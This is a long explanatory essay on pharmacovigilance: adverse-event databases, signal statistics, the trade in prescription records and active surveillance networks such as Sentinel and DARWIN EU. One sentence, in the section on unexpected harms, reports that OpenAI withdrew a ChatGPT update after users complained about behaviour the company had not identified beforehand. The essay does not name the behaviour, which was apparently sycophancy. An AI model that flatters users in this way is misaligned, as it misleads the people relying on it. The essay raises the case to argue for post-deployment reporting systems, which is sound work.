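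On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaces FAERS and will eventually cover every product the agency regulates, including vaccines, medical devices and tobacco. The FDA had been processing about six million reports a year in seven separate databases. It now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. The launch did not change what companies must submit, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* reasonably questions how the agency will check the credibility of reports it publishes so quickly.

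The new dashboard showed 32.8 million drug reports on launch day, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026). That is 6.5 million more than Panajotovikj and Mestres counted ten weeks earlier. Only about 387,000 of the reports had arrived in 2026, so the two sources evidently count reports differently. By the dashboard's count, the FDA has received more than two million drug reports every year since 2018.

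The databases also differ in who reports. Consumers send 53% of the FAERS reports whose source is known, while doctors send 71% of the reports in Japan's national database. Many reports lack basic facts. Lakhan found that 38.5% of the FDA's reports had no patient age, and Panajotovikj and Mestres found that only 5.8% of VigiBase's reports included the patient's weight.

### Finding a signal without a denominator

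Suppose the woman's drug now has 30 reports of liver failure. Analysts don't know how many people have taken the drug, so they can't calculate the rate of liver failure among users. Instead, they use disproportionality analysis, in which they check whether liver failure makes up a larger share of the reports about this drug than of the reports about all other drugs.

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other events | Total |
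|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,970 | d = 496,030 | 499,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 3.0% ÷ 0.595% ≈ 5.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. It divides the ratio of liver failure to other events for this drug by the same ratio for all other drugs:

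ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (30 × 496,030) ÷ (970 × 2,970) ≈ 5.2

The two results are close because liver failure accounts for a small share of the reports in both rows. They differ more when an event accounts for a large share of a drug's reports.

Chance could also produce a high ratio, so analysts calculate a confidence interval. The standard error of the natural logarithm of the PRR is √[1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)], which is about 0.18 here. That gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.5 to 7.2. Panajotovikj and Mestres flag a drug and an event if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least five reports, and this example meets both conditions, with a lower end of roughly 3.5 and 30 reports of liver failure.

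Ratios based on a few reports are much less reliable. One such ratio divides the number of reports observed by the number expected if the drug had the same mix of reports as the whole database. Liver failure accounts for 3,000 of the 500,000 reports in the table, or 0.6%, so the expected number among this drug's 1,000 reports is 6. The observed number is 30, which gives a ratio of 5. If the expected number for a rare event is 0.01, a single report, perhaps a coding error, gives a ratio of 100.

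Such accidents are common because there are so many combinations to check. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 8,485 drugs and 24,537 event terms across four databases, or more than 200 million possible pairs. Most pairs never appear in a report, but an analyst who ranked the rest by raw ratio would find many pairs with only one report at the top.

Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from the assumption that a typical drug has no special connection with a typical event, so that the true ratio is probably near 1. The data then have to move the estimate away from 1, and one report cannot move it far. A simple version adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number before dividing. (In Bayesian terms, this is the average estimate after combining the reports with a prior belief worth half an expected report.)

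| Observed reports | Expected reports | Raw ratio | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 6 | 5 | 4.7 |

The single report falls from first place to last, while the estimate for liver failure hardly changes. Three reports of something very rare still stand out, as they should. But shrinkage can delay the detection of a real harm when only one or two people have reported it. This is one reason staff still read individual cases. A well-documented case in which symptoms stopped when the patient came off the drug and returned when they restarted it may be more convincing than any ratio.

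### From a high ratio to a warning

Most statistical alerts do not justify any action. In 2025 EMA produced 14,555 screening reports on 2,799 active substances. It examined 1,201 potential signals in detail. About 68% of these came from screening EudraVigilance, and most of the rest came from medical journals. EMA closed 894 of the 1,201 and sent 33 to the EU's drug safety committee.

National regulators contributed another 27 signals, so the committee assessed 60 in all. It recommended changes to the information that doctors and patients receive for 26 signals, decided that routine monitoring was enough for 12, sent one to a formal review, and was still assessing 21 at the end of the year. A high PRR is thus a reason to examine the cases, and most of the work comes afterwards.

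In an EU pilot that began in 2018, manufacturers of selected drugs searched EudraVigilance for signals and notified regulators of any they found. EMA reports that they had sent 61 notifications by December 2025, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU has now ended the pilot. A regulator that had relied on these notifications instead of doing its own screening would have learned very little. The results don't show that the companies missed or hid harms, since they could also raise concerns in their periodic reports.

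### Why reports do not give a rate

All four numbers in the table are counts of reports, and how many cases they represent depends on how often people report. A PRR of 5 therefore does not mean that the drug makes liver failure five times as likely.

The same 30 reports and PRR of 5.0 are consistent with rates that differ by a factor of a hundred. If doctors and patients report one case in ten, the 30 reports stand for 300 cases. That is 3 per 10,000 if a million people took the drug, and 3 per 100,000 if ten million did. If only one case in a hundred is reported and a million people took the drug, the rate is 3 per 1,000. A regulator might withdraw an arthritis drug at the highest of these rates and only add a warning at the lowest.

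Nobody knows what share of reactions is reported for most drugs. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 systematic review covered studies that compared reports with other counts of drug reactions, and it found that under-reporting was widespread, even for serious reactions. One in ten is therefore an illustration, and no single figure should be applied to every drug. The share probably varies with how severe the reaction is, how new the drug is and whether the doctor considers the drug a possible cause.

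Under-reporting does less damage to the ratios than to the rates. If people report only a tenth of everything, all four cells shrink equally and the ratio stays the same. If they report new drugs twice as readily as old ones, both cells in the new drug's row double, and the ROR is again unchanged. The same is true if they report liver failure more readily than headaches, whichever drug is involved. (The PRR changes slightly in this last case.)

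The ratio does change when publicity links one drug to one harm. If a newspaper story about the arthritis drug and liver failure doubles the reports in cell *a* from 30 to 60, the ROR rises from 5.2 to 10.3, even if no more patients fall ill. Publicity about the same harm from a different drug lowers the ratio, which analysts call masking. If a scare about another drug adds 3,000 reports of liver failure to cell *c*, the arthritis drug's PRR drops from 5.0 to 2.5. Covid-19 vaccines were an obvious masking risk, since they appear in 13.9% of all reports in VigiBase and 57.8% of those in VAERS, the American vaccine database. Panajotovikj and Mestres excluded them from their signal analysis.

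Lakhan says that media attention, regulators' warnings and lawsuits can prompt reports, but doesn't measure their effects. Ranitidine (Zantac), a heartburn drug that had been on sale for decades, has 356,186 reports, among the highest totals for any product. The FDA asked companies to withdraw it in 2020 because it could contain a probable carcinogen, and tens of thousands of users sued. Litigation probably produced many of the reports, though the total alone can't prove this. Lawyers send 2.5% of FAERS reports with a known source, a larger share than in VigiBase or the Japanese database.

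Even perfect reporting would not settle whether a drug caused the harm. The woman's liver damage might have come from her other medicines, her arthritis or an undiagnosed infection. A hepatitis drug would attract many reports of liver failure however safe it was, because its users already have diseased livers. Better statistical methods can adjust for some of these factors, but only if the reports include the relevant facts, and many omit even the patient's age.

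### Harms nobody was looking for

Despite these faults, regulators have good reasons to keep collecting reports. The FDA's seven old databases cost about $37 million a year to run and took in about six million reports, or roughly $6 per report. That figure excludes the time doctors spend writing reports and companies spend processing them, but it is still cheap for a system that covers every drug from its first day on sale. *Evaluation of the safety profile of rotavirus vaccines* likewise says that spontaneous reporting provides the most information for the lowest maintenance cost. It can also detect harms from drugs with too few users for a conventional study, such as orphan medicines.

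The greatest advantage of spontaneous reporting is that nobody has to guess the harm in advance. In 2025, the EU's committee assessed a signal of skin reactions around the tattoos of people taking certain cancer drugs. It also assessed a signal involving enzalutamide, a prostate cancer drug that can interfere with a laboratory test and make a patient's level of the heart drug digoxin look too high. A doctor who trusted the false result might cut a dose that the patient needed. Both signals led to changes in the product information. Few trial investigators are likely to ask participants about their tattoos, but a patient or doctor who notices something odd can report it.

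AI users have found problems in the same way. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after people complained online about behaviour the company had not identified beforehand. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), who describe this case in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, say that social media is a poor substitute for a reporting system because it favours problems that make popular posts.

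Spontaneous reporting depends on someone suspecting the drug. Doctors are most likely to suspect a drug when the harm is rare and striking and occurs soon after the first dose. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient had a heart attack after a year on rofecoxib had many likelier explanations, and might never have thought to report it.

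## Usage data and how they became a commercial product

Regulators have to rely on others' records to count the people who took a drug. The manufacturer knows how many tablets it shipped, but not who took them, for how long or for what illness. Pharmacies record every prescription they fill, so they know more, as do the insurers and others who pay them. Drug laws gave regulators the manufacturers' figures, but no law in the United States gave the FDA the pharmacies' records, and a private market in those records developed instead.

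### What manufacturers have to estimate

EU law requires a company's periodic safety reports to include its sales volumes, any prescription figures it holds and an estimate of how many people have been exposed to the drug. Under an international guideline from 2012, companies should give separate estimates for trial participants and ordinary patients, and explain their method. If the company can't count patients, it may count days of treatment, prescriptions or tablets. In the US, companies must tell the FDA each year how many units of each strength they have distributed.

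Suppose a company has shipped 90 million tablets and assumes that patients take one a day. That makes 90 million days of treatment, or about 246,000 patient-years. The same total could come from about 246,000 people who each took the drug for a year or from three million who each took a 30-day course. A harm that occurs only in the first weeks of treatment would have about twelve times as many chances to appear in the second case, but the company can't tell from sales alone which case is true.

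Other errors add to this. Some of the shipped tablets are still on a wholesaler's shelf, and doctors may prescribe two a day where the company assumed one. Once generic versions go on sale, each manufacturer sees only its own share of the market. Under the guideline, companies should also break the estimate down by age, sex and reason for treatment where the data exist, but a count of shipped tablets contains none of these. Estimates based on sales can probably distinguish a drug with thousands of users from one with millions, but they are little help in working out whether a harm falls mainly on the elderly. Both the company and the regulator need prescription data for that.

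### The trade in prescription records

IMS, the best-known seller of prescription data, began in the 1950s by selling market figures to drug companies. It merged with a research firm in 2016 and is now called IQVIA. According to *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc*, a legal briefing by the US Congressional Research Service, data firms buy records from pharmacies, combine them and sell the results mostly to drug manufacturers. The manufacturers' sales representatives use a doctor's prescribing history to decide what to say on a visit. The firms also sell to researchers, but that market is far smaller. The product was thus designed for marketing, and its use in drug safety was a by-product.

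It is still much better than a count of tablets. For its National Prescription Audit, IQVIA collects data every day from pharmacies that handle 93% of US outpatient prescriptions, and then projects a national total. (The company's 2026 brochure disclaims any guarantee that the data are complete or accurate, as sellers tend to.)

The FDA also became a regular customer. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Can Fund Use Of Rx Utilization Databases Under PDUFA III* reported that the agency could spend user fees on databases of prescription drug use. Drug companies pay those fees, so they have in effect helped the regulator buy data they were already buying for themselves.

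In 2014 the FDA signed a five-year, $16.3 million contract for outpatient data with a subsidiary of Symphony Health Solutions, a rival of IMS. *FDA to Spend $16M to Track National Prescribing Trends* (Gaffney, 2014) reports that the agency wanted to see which drugs patients take, for how long and with what other drugs, and their age and sex but not their identity. The agency had already used similar data to show the growth in opioid use. The FDA's *Access to Inpatient Hospital Drug Utilization Data* (2020) explains that hospital figures supply "a denominator, or context, for understanding adverse event reports". IQVIA won the latest hospital contract in July 2025 against two other bidders. The contract is worth up to $4.5 million over five years, according to *75F40125D00014*, a page on the government contract tracker HigherGov.

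These contracts average about $3.3 million and $0.9 million a year, far less than the $37 million a year the FDA was spending on its old report databases. The terms may matter more than the price. Under conditions posted on a British government contracts site, IQVIA keeps ownership of its intellectual property and licenses clients to use it. Under IQVIA's *Data Disclosure Policy* (2022), client licences cover internal use only, and a client needs written consent before showing the data to anyone else, even in a lawsuit or a government investigation.

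Those are general terms, and the FDA negotiates its own. But the bidding documents for the FDA's *Access to Outpatient Longitudinal Data IDIQ*, a 2025 call for new suppliers, include procedures and forms for "data disclosure clearance". FDA safety reviews that use purchased figures have carried a notice that nobody may release the figures outside the agency without the contractor's approval. The FDA publishes many such figures, so the firms evidently often agree. Even so, a regulator may need a company's permission to show doctors a number it used to decide on a warning.

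Academics can face tighter limits. The University of Maryland School of Pharmacy's *IQVIA Data Access Agreement*, which covers a sample of insurance claims from 2007 to 2015, bars users from naming any drug or company in a publication. A researcher who used that sample to show that one painkiller caused more heart attacks than another could not have published the name of either drug. Many published studies based on IQVIA data do name drugs, so this restriction is not universal.

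Buyers don't always have a choice of seller either. In 2022 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted weekly prescription figures, partly to see which drugs doctors might be prescribing off-label for Covid-19. It planned to give IQVIA the contract without competition because it believed no other vendor could do the work, according to GovForum's *CDC to award contract for Prescription Drug Use Data Tracking Services*.

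### Source Informatics

Governments in England and the US tried to restrict the trade, and both lost in court. They objected to marketing, mainly because of its effect on their drug spending, and were not trying to obtain the data for drug safety.

In England, Source Informatics, a company in the IMS group, paid pharmacists £150 a year for prescription data from their computers. It also gave £15 to a charity chosen by each GP who cooperated, according to Swan Turton's *Anonymised medical data not protected by law of confidence*. The pharmacists removed the patients' names but kept the GP's name and the drug, which were the valuable parts. The Department of Health said in a policy document that such schemes breached patients' confidence, and a High Court judge agreed in May 1999.

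The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in December 1999. According to CMS Law-Now's *Identical Information* (2000), the court reasoned that the law of confidence exists to protect a patient's privacy. Patients do not own the prescription form or the information on it, and cannot control what others do with that information as long as their privacy is safe. The judges decided that selling anonymised data should not trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience. They refused to consider whether better-targeted marketing would raise the NHS's drugs bill.

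The department disliked the scheme largely because of its cost but argued against it on privacy grounds, and the court treated privacy as the real objection. The General Medical Council and the Medical Research Council had sided with the company (Richards, 2000, *Court sanctions use of anonymised patient data*), which didn't help the department.

Ministers then tried legislation, with a clause in the Health and Social Care Bill that would have let them restrict the use of anonymised patient data. In his *Letter to Observer from John Denham*, the minister responsible for the bill asked: "Why should companies make money out of patients and the NHS in this way?"

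By then many people besides the data firms had a stake in the trade. Hansard's *Patient data*, the official record of the Commons debate, shows opponents of the clause arguing that companies needed the data to monitor harms and withdraw products. The director of the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, had signed a letter against it. Sir George Young told the House that rural pharmacies welcomed the extra income because their NHS pay had fallen. Peter Brand, an MP and GP, offered perhaps the best solution, which was to make the anonymised data available to everyone so that nobody could profit from exclusive access.

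Parliament dropped the provisions on anonymised data in May 2001, but the Act kept section 60. According to the *Health and Social Care Act 2001 Explanatory Notes* (2001), this section lets ministers make regulations that require the disclosure of patient information for medical purposes. The regulations must improve care or serve the public interest, and both Houses must approve them. Although the government had failed to stop the sale of prescription data, it could now compel people to supply data for uses such as cancer registries.

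### Sorrell v. IMS Health

New Hampshire, Maine and Vermont passed laws against using doctors' prescribing records for marketing. Vermont's 2007 law barred pharmacies and insurers from selling records that identified a doctor, and drug companies from using them in marketing, unless the doctor consented. The state wanted to protect doctors' privacy and to cut spending on expensive branded drugs.

Data firms and manufacturers argued that the laws violated their freedom of speech. One federal appeals court upheld the New Hampshire and Maine laws, reasoning that a state may regulate prescription data like any other commodity. Another struck down Vermont's law. In 2011 the Supreme Court sided with the companies by six votes to three.

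The majority held that creating and sharing information is speech. Vermont had singled out one type of content, marketing, and one type of speaker, drug companies, so the Court examined the law with particular suspicion. The privacy argument failed because the law let many other people have the records. An academic could obtain them without the doctor's consent, and the state could use them in its own campaign for cheaper drugs. The Court also rejected the argument about costs, holding that a state may not burden truthful speech because it fears that doctors will find it persuasive.

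Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, viewing the law as ordinary business regulation. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011)* quotes his observation that the Court had never stopped a government from restricting the use of information "gathered pursuant to a regulatory mandate", whether officials or private firms held it. He feared that companies would challenge many routine rules in the same way.

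The decision makes it hard for a state to let most people use a dataset while keeping it from marketers. It does not make the data firms owners of the records. It also leaves open whether a state could require pharmacies to send the same records to a regulator, which Vermont had not tried to do.

### Prescription Event Monitoring

England already had another source of prescription data, because pharmacies send details of each prescription to an NHS office to be paid for the medicines they dispense. Around 1980 Bill Inman, a doctor who had helped to build the Yellow Card scheme, realised that these payment records could identify a new drug's first users. He set up a research unit in Southampton to follow these patients, and called the method Prescription Event Monitoring.

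The payment office sent the unit details of prescriptions for selected new drugs. Some months later the unit posted a green form to each patient's GP, asking for every new diagnosis, hospital referral or death since the prescription, whether or not anyone suspected the drug. A heart attack in a 70-year-old would go on the form even if the doctor blamed the patient's age.

A typical study covered more than 10,000 patients, several times as many as took part in most drugs' trials before approval. Because the unit knew how many patients it had asked about, it could calculate rates. But GPs returned only a little over half of the forms, and patients whose GPs didn't reply may have fared differently. The method also missed drugs dispensed in hospitals, and a filled prescription doesn't prove that the patient took the medicine.

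### The General Practice Research Database

The other British source began as a business in 1987, when a company called VAMP (Value Added Medical Products) started a databank of anonymised records from GPs' computers. VAMP gave practices free computers in exchange for their data, on condition that doctors logged every consultation and noted the reason for every prescription. The databank therefore linked each drug to the illness it was meant to treat, which sales figures do not.

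The news and data company Reuters bought VAMP in 1993. It gave the research database to the Department of Health the next year, on condition that people used it for non-profit research, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *GPRD Database Description* (2010). Ministers didn't tell Parliament why Reuters gave it away. The firm may have found that the data cost more to maintain than they earned.

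The government had no overall plan for the database. In June 1994 it was still in talks with Reuters and had arranged a seminar to ask researchers and drug companies how to manage the data. It accepted the gift on 8 September. In October it had not yet decided whether to contribute funding beyond the following March (Hansard, 1994). By February 1995 it had put the national census office in charge of daily operations and licensed two researchers to use the data for pharmacovigilance and other purposes. It expected fees to cover most of the costs (Hansard, 1995).

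By 1998, when Lawson, Sherman and Hollowell described it in *The General Practice Research Database*, the database had taken that name and linked prescriptions to diagnoses for 3.4 million patients. Any genuine researcher could apply to use it, subject to checks on ethics and method. The transfer kept the database going and put access under public rules, but researchers in Boston had already worked with the data when VAMP owned them. In December 1995 the Boston group, led by Hershel Jick, used the records to show that women on certain newer contraceptive pills had about twice the risk of blood clots as women on an older type.

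Britain's drug regulator, the MHRA, later took over the database. The MHRA could then use the records to investigate suspected harms without buying a licence from a data firm.

### Timing or health systems

These cases appear to support the argument for establishing access rights early. The FDA had no right to prescription records, a market formed, and the agency now licenses the data it needs on terms agreed with a private seller. When governments tried to restrict the market, pharmacists, researchers and companies that had come to rely on it opposed them.

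But Britain has its data because the NHS needed it to pay for prescriptions, not because the country passed a drug safety law in time. The NHS has paid for most of Britain's prescriptions since 1948. The US had no equivalent payer, and in 1962 its pharmacies kept their records on paper. If Congress had ordered them to report every prescription that year, the FDA would have received far more paper than it could read. When the US government began paying for older people's outpatient prescriptions through Medicare in 2006, it also acquired records that the FDA could use for safety studies. This suggests that who pays for the drugs explains more of the difference than when regulators asked for the data.

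The General Practice Research Database also counts against the timing argument, since it was a commercial product for seven years before the state obtained it. But it is weak evidence that governments can count on recovering data late, because Reuters chose to give it up. IQVIA is unlikely to do the same with its prescription data, which are the core of a profitable business.

A private market existed even where a public body held the data. Source Informatics was buying data from English pharmacies while the NHS held details of the same prescriptions. The difference was that English drug safety researchers did not depend on the company. Under government directions, the payment office has since supplied data each month on every prescription dispensed in the community, including patient information, as specified in NHS Digital's *NHSBSA Medicines Data Provision Notice*.

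Under the American arrangement, the FDA can still get usage data, and there is little evidence that it missed a particular danger because it had to buy them. The arrangement more clearly disadvantages doctors and independent researchers. To check the FDA's estimate of how many people took a drug, they may have to buy the same data and accept the seller's conditions on what they can publish.

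## Active surveillance through health records

The prescription figures the FDA buys show how many people took a drug, but usually not what happened to them afterwards. Health insurers' records can show both. If an insurer pays for a patient's arthritis drug in March and her hospital treatment for liver failure in April, it has a record of each, whether or not her doctor suspected a link. Active surveillance of such records lets analysts calculate the rate of harm among a drug's users and compare it with the rate among users of another drug. FDA's *The Sentinel Initiative* (2011), a report to Congress, lists heart attacks and fractures among the harms that active surveillance should help to detect.

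The FDA's Sentinel System is one of the largest networks of this kind. Most of its data come from insurers that had no legal duty to provide them, and this shaped much of its design.

### Access by contract

Section 905 of the US *Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007*, which set the targets of 25 million and then 100 million patients, lists sources the FDA should use "as available", including Medicare data, insurance claims and records of drug purchases. It also let the agency contract with private organisations and authorised $25 million a year from 2008 to 2012. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately, and the FDA's staff decided not to press for it. According to *The Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons*, they feared that dedicated funding would bring pressure for a "quick, splashy outcome", so they paid for the project from the drug centre's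 general budget.

The insurers and hospitals had several reasons to refuse. Besides the risks to privacy, their records could reveal that a hospital had too many surgical complications or that an insurer had wrongly denied claims. Contractors also warned the FDA that a central database would attract lawyers looking for evidence of malpractice. Kaiser Permanente, a large non-profit health system, would not consider sending its records to a central database.

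The FDA therefore let each organisation keep its own data and paid it roughly what it cost to take part. It turned away some organisations that wanted a lot of money and had no new data to offer. The contracts set deadlines for answering queries, and the arrangement seems to have worked. Richard Platt, who ran the system's operations at the insurer Harvard Pilgrim, could not recall any partner declining a query it had the data to answer.

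The data stay in place, but each insurer stores its records differently, so Sentinel's partners convert a copy of their data to a common format, with the same tables and variable names for prescriptions, diagnoses and periods of insurance. The same program can then run on every partner's data. Conversion is expensive for partners that have never shared data. Each time partners update the copy, they must also run software that checks more than 900 of its features for errors.

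The FDA tried another design with Medicare and the military and veterans' health systems. According to a 2010 FDA progress report, these partners agreed on a common study plan, but each wrote its own program to carry it out. This avoids the conversion work, but if two partners get different results, analysts must work out whether the patients differed or the programmers interpreted the plan differently.

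### One query from question to decision

In September 2016 the FDA approved ustekinumab (Stelara) for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The drug suppresses part of the immune system, and such drugs can make serious infections more likely. The FDA could have ordered the manufacturer to study this risk, but decided that Sentinel's data were good enough for the agency to study it itself.

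FDA scientists start a query by specifying the patients, drug, harm and period to examine. Programmers at the Sentinel Operations Center turn this into code and send it to the insurers. Each insurer runs the code on its own computers, checks the output and returns a summary. Suppose one insurer finds 60 serious infections in 3,000 patient-years of treatment and another finds 30 in 2,000. The centre adds these to get 90 infections in 5,000 patient-years, or 18 per 1,000, without seeing anyone's medical history.

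A comparison with another drug takes more work, because its users may be older or sicker. The program can use each patient's recorded age, diagnoses and treatments to estimate how likely that patient was to receive one drug instead of the other. It then compares patients with similar estimates. Occasionally a summary is not enough, and the centre asks for some patients' medical records to confirm the diagnosis.

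The FDA concluded that ustekinumab's label already described the infection risk adequately and took no action. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) dates the completion to 2023 in one place and 2024 in another, so the answer took at least six years. Enough patients must take a drug for long enough before Sentinel can answer such a question. Of 12 drugs with studies planned at approval, seven were still at the stage of counting users at the end of 2024. Slow computing is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay, because partners have been able to answer standard queries within weeks since 2012, according to the Sentinel Initiative's official history.

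### Deciding whether the data are sufficient

The 2007 Act bars the FDA from ordering a company to run a post-marketing study unless the agency first finds that neither adverse event reports nor Sentinel would be sufficient. Under FDA guidance, this judgement depends on the data and the available methods of analysis. The records must identify the right patients, the drug and a comparison treatment, the harm, and other factors that might explain the harm.

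The FDA's two assessments of Sentinel, covering 2016 to 2024, list 579 safety concerns, and the agency found the system's main database insufficient for 333 of them (58%). For concerns raised before a drug's approval, the share was 88% from 2016 to 2021. This somewhat exaggerates the database's weakness, because officials generally record the reasons for insufficiency only when they are about to order a company study.

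The reasons for 2022 to 2024 are more informative. The counts below exclude open-ended searches for harms in pregnancy, and one concern can have several reasons.

| What the database lacked | Safety concerns affected |
|---|---|
| Test results, vital signs and similar clinical data | 60 |
| Diagnosis codes that describe the condition well enough | 43 |
| A tested method of finding the condition from codes | 25 |
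| Information found only in doctors' notes | 25 |
| Long enough follow-up | 25 |
| A link to another source, such as dental records | 21 |
| Use of medicines bought without a prescription | 9 |
| Enough patients | 3 |

The number of patients in the database was almost never the obstacle. Insurers collect claims to pay bills, so a claim shows that a patient had a liver test but usually not the result. If a harm has no billing code, or patients never seek treatment for it, adding another 50 million people to the database will not help. Even when a harm has a good code, the data can be insufficient. Of the patients an existing method identifies as having PML, a rare brain infection, 90% truly have it. The FDA still wanted either a review of medical records or a method developed in patients with multiple sclerosis, the group taking the drugs in question.

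For the hardest questions, where Sentinel is insufficient, the FDA can order the company to do the study, which often takes more than six years. Otherwise the FDA does the work itself, and the number of risks it has taken on in this way has grown slowly. *FDA Officials, Key Stakeholders Reflect on Sentinel's Evolution* (Mezher, 2018) reported nine risks for five products. The following year, FDA officials reported more than 18 in DIA Global Forum's *FDA's Sentinel System*. By the end of 2024 the total was 26 for 11 drugs, and the agency had finished assessing 16.

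To reduce the number of questions its main database cannot answer, the FDA has built a second network that links claims to clinical records. Its commercial part covers over 21 million people, and four academic institutions add 4.5 million, with access to some doctors' notes. Workshop slides from the Sentinel System (2024) describe a plan to use the linked records for these questions. The network is smaller than the main database, which will make some rare harms harder to study.

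### Confounding and delay

Missing clinical detail also makes comparisons between drugs less reliable. Suppose 4% of severely ill patients and 1% of mildly ill patients develop an infection, whether they take a new drug or an old one. If 70% of the new drug's users are severely ill but only 30% of the old drug's users are, the infection rates will be 3.1% and 1.9%. If the records omit severity, the new drug will appear to raise the risk of infection by about 60%, even though it is as safe as the old one.

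This is confounding, in which a difference between the patients looks like an effect of the drug. Analysts can correct for severity if the records contain it, but insurance claims often omit blood pressure, weight and smoking. Between 2022 and 2024, missing test results or similar data prevented adequate adjustment for 30 safety concerns, and missing doctors' notes did so for 22. Adding more patients reduces an estimate's random error but does not correct for confounding.

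Claims also arrive late because hospitals take time to bill, insurers query and correct the bills, and partners update their research copies only periodically. When a manufacturer's production halt caused a shortage of the cancer drug methotrexate in 2023, the FDA turned to a smaller part of Sentinel with more recent data and to hospital records updated every two to four weeks. Claims can also miss harms that take years to appear, such as cancer, because many Americans change insurers too often to be followed for that long.

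### Sequential testing

When the harm is known in advance and should appear quickly, analysts can check the data repeatedly as they arrive. But each additional check raises the risk of a false alarm. With large counts, an analyst who runs 20 ordinary tests at the 5% level on accumulating data has roughly a one in four chance of at least one false alarm.

Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed a widely used solution for vaccine monitoring, the maximised sequential probability ratio test. Let *c* be the number of cases observed so far and *μ* the number expected if the product adds no risk. Suppose the true rate is *r* times the expected one. Under the usual model for rare events, the Poisson distribution, the observed count is *r*ᶜ × e^(−(*r* − 1)*μ*) times as probable as it would be with no added risk. This ratio is largest when *r* = *c*/*μ*. Substituting that value and taking the logarithm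 gives the test statistic:

LLR = *c* × ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*) when *c* is greater than *μ*, and 0 otherwise.

Before monitoring begins, the analysts choose a threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm across all planned checks below a limit such as 5%. Suppose they expect two cases of pancreatitis a month among users of a new diabetes drug and plan five monthly checks. A threshold of 2.5 gives about a 3.5% chance of a false alarm over the five checks.

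| Month | Expected so far | Observed so far | LLR | Alarm level, ordinary test | Alarm level, sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.22 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 0.92 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 1.67 | 11 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 3.09 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | | | 16 | 18 |

In this example, the sequential test raises the alarm in month 4, one month later than an ordinary 5% test run each month would. But it lowers the total chance of a false alarm from about 8.4% to 3.5%, and this advantage grows with the number of checks.

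The test corrects only for chance, not for errors in the expected number of cases. If the normal rate of pancreatitis in these patients were really three cases a month, a harmless drug would have more than a one-in-four chance of triggering an alarm. The expected number therefore has to be estimated as carefully as the test is designed. The FDA has added sequential testing to Sentinel's standard tools and demonstrated it on Covid-19 treatments.

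Sequential testing still requires someone to specify which harm to look for. In its early years the FDA mostly used Sentinel to examine existing concerns, because a broad search would have produced too many false positives. It now also uses TreeScan, software that groups diagnoses into a tree, from specific conditions up to broad categories, and tests every branch while correcting for the number of tests. In 2022 the agency tried it on three drugs with at least 25,000 new users each. For semaglutide (Ozempic) it mainly found nausea and other known effects. Two later searches produced alerts that merited formal investigation, but the FDA closed both investigations at the first stage. By the end of 2024 none of these searches had led to a new warning, so spontaneous reports remain the better-proven way to find unexpected harms.

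### The Vaccine Safety Datalink and DARWIN EU

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990, and the Datalink used several of these methods before Sentinel existed. Its members are health systems, most of which both insure and treat their patients, so researchers can check a suspicious diagnosis against the medical record. The members at first sent their data to the CDC every year, but since 2001 they have kept the data and run the CDC's programs on it themselves.

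Weekly updates make the Datalink well suited to sequential testing. In 2008 it showed that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused more fever-related seizures in toddlers than giving the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. A later estimate was about one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. Vaccines are easier to monitor this way than most drugs because the date of exposure is clear and many harms appear within weeks. But the Datalink covers only a few per cent of Americans, and outside researchers have long disputed the limits on access to its data.

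EMA launched its network, DARWIN EU, in 2022. By early 2025 it had 30 data partners in 16 countries, with records on about 180 million patients. A coordination centre at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam sends analyses to the partners, which return summaries. The partners use OMOP, a common data format developed by an international research community, so a DARWIN program can also run on many databases outside the network.

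| | Sentinel | Vaccine Safety Datalink | DARWIN EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator or agency | FDA | CDC | EMA |
| Main records | Insurance claims | Records of health systems | Records of GPs and hospitals, disease registries, claims |
| Main strength | Many patients with complete bills while insured | Frequent updates and easy access to medical records | Clinical detail from many countries |
| Main weakness | Little clinical detail | Few patients | Records differ between countries |

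DARWIN's sources differ in what they record. A GP's records may omit drugs given in hospital, while a hospital's records may end when the patient goes home. A common format cannot fill these gaps, so EMA has to choose suitable partners for each question.

DARWIN's partners take part voluntarily, as Sentinel's do, but the European Health Data Space regulation will require holders of health data to make it available for approved research and regulatory purposes. The regulation came into force in March 2025, and most of these duties apply from March 2029. Europe will then have the legal obligation that the US Congress left out in 2007, although nobody yet knows how well it will work.

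### Sentinel's reach and results

Sentinel's records cover 371 million patient identifiers, more than the population of the United States, because they go back to 2000 and can count a person who changes insurer twice. A better measure of current coverage is the 128.7 million people who were enrolled and adding new data in April 2024, up from 70 million in 2019. The recent growth includes Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and has more than doubled the number of births Sentinel can link to the mother's records.

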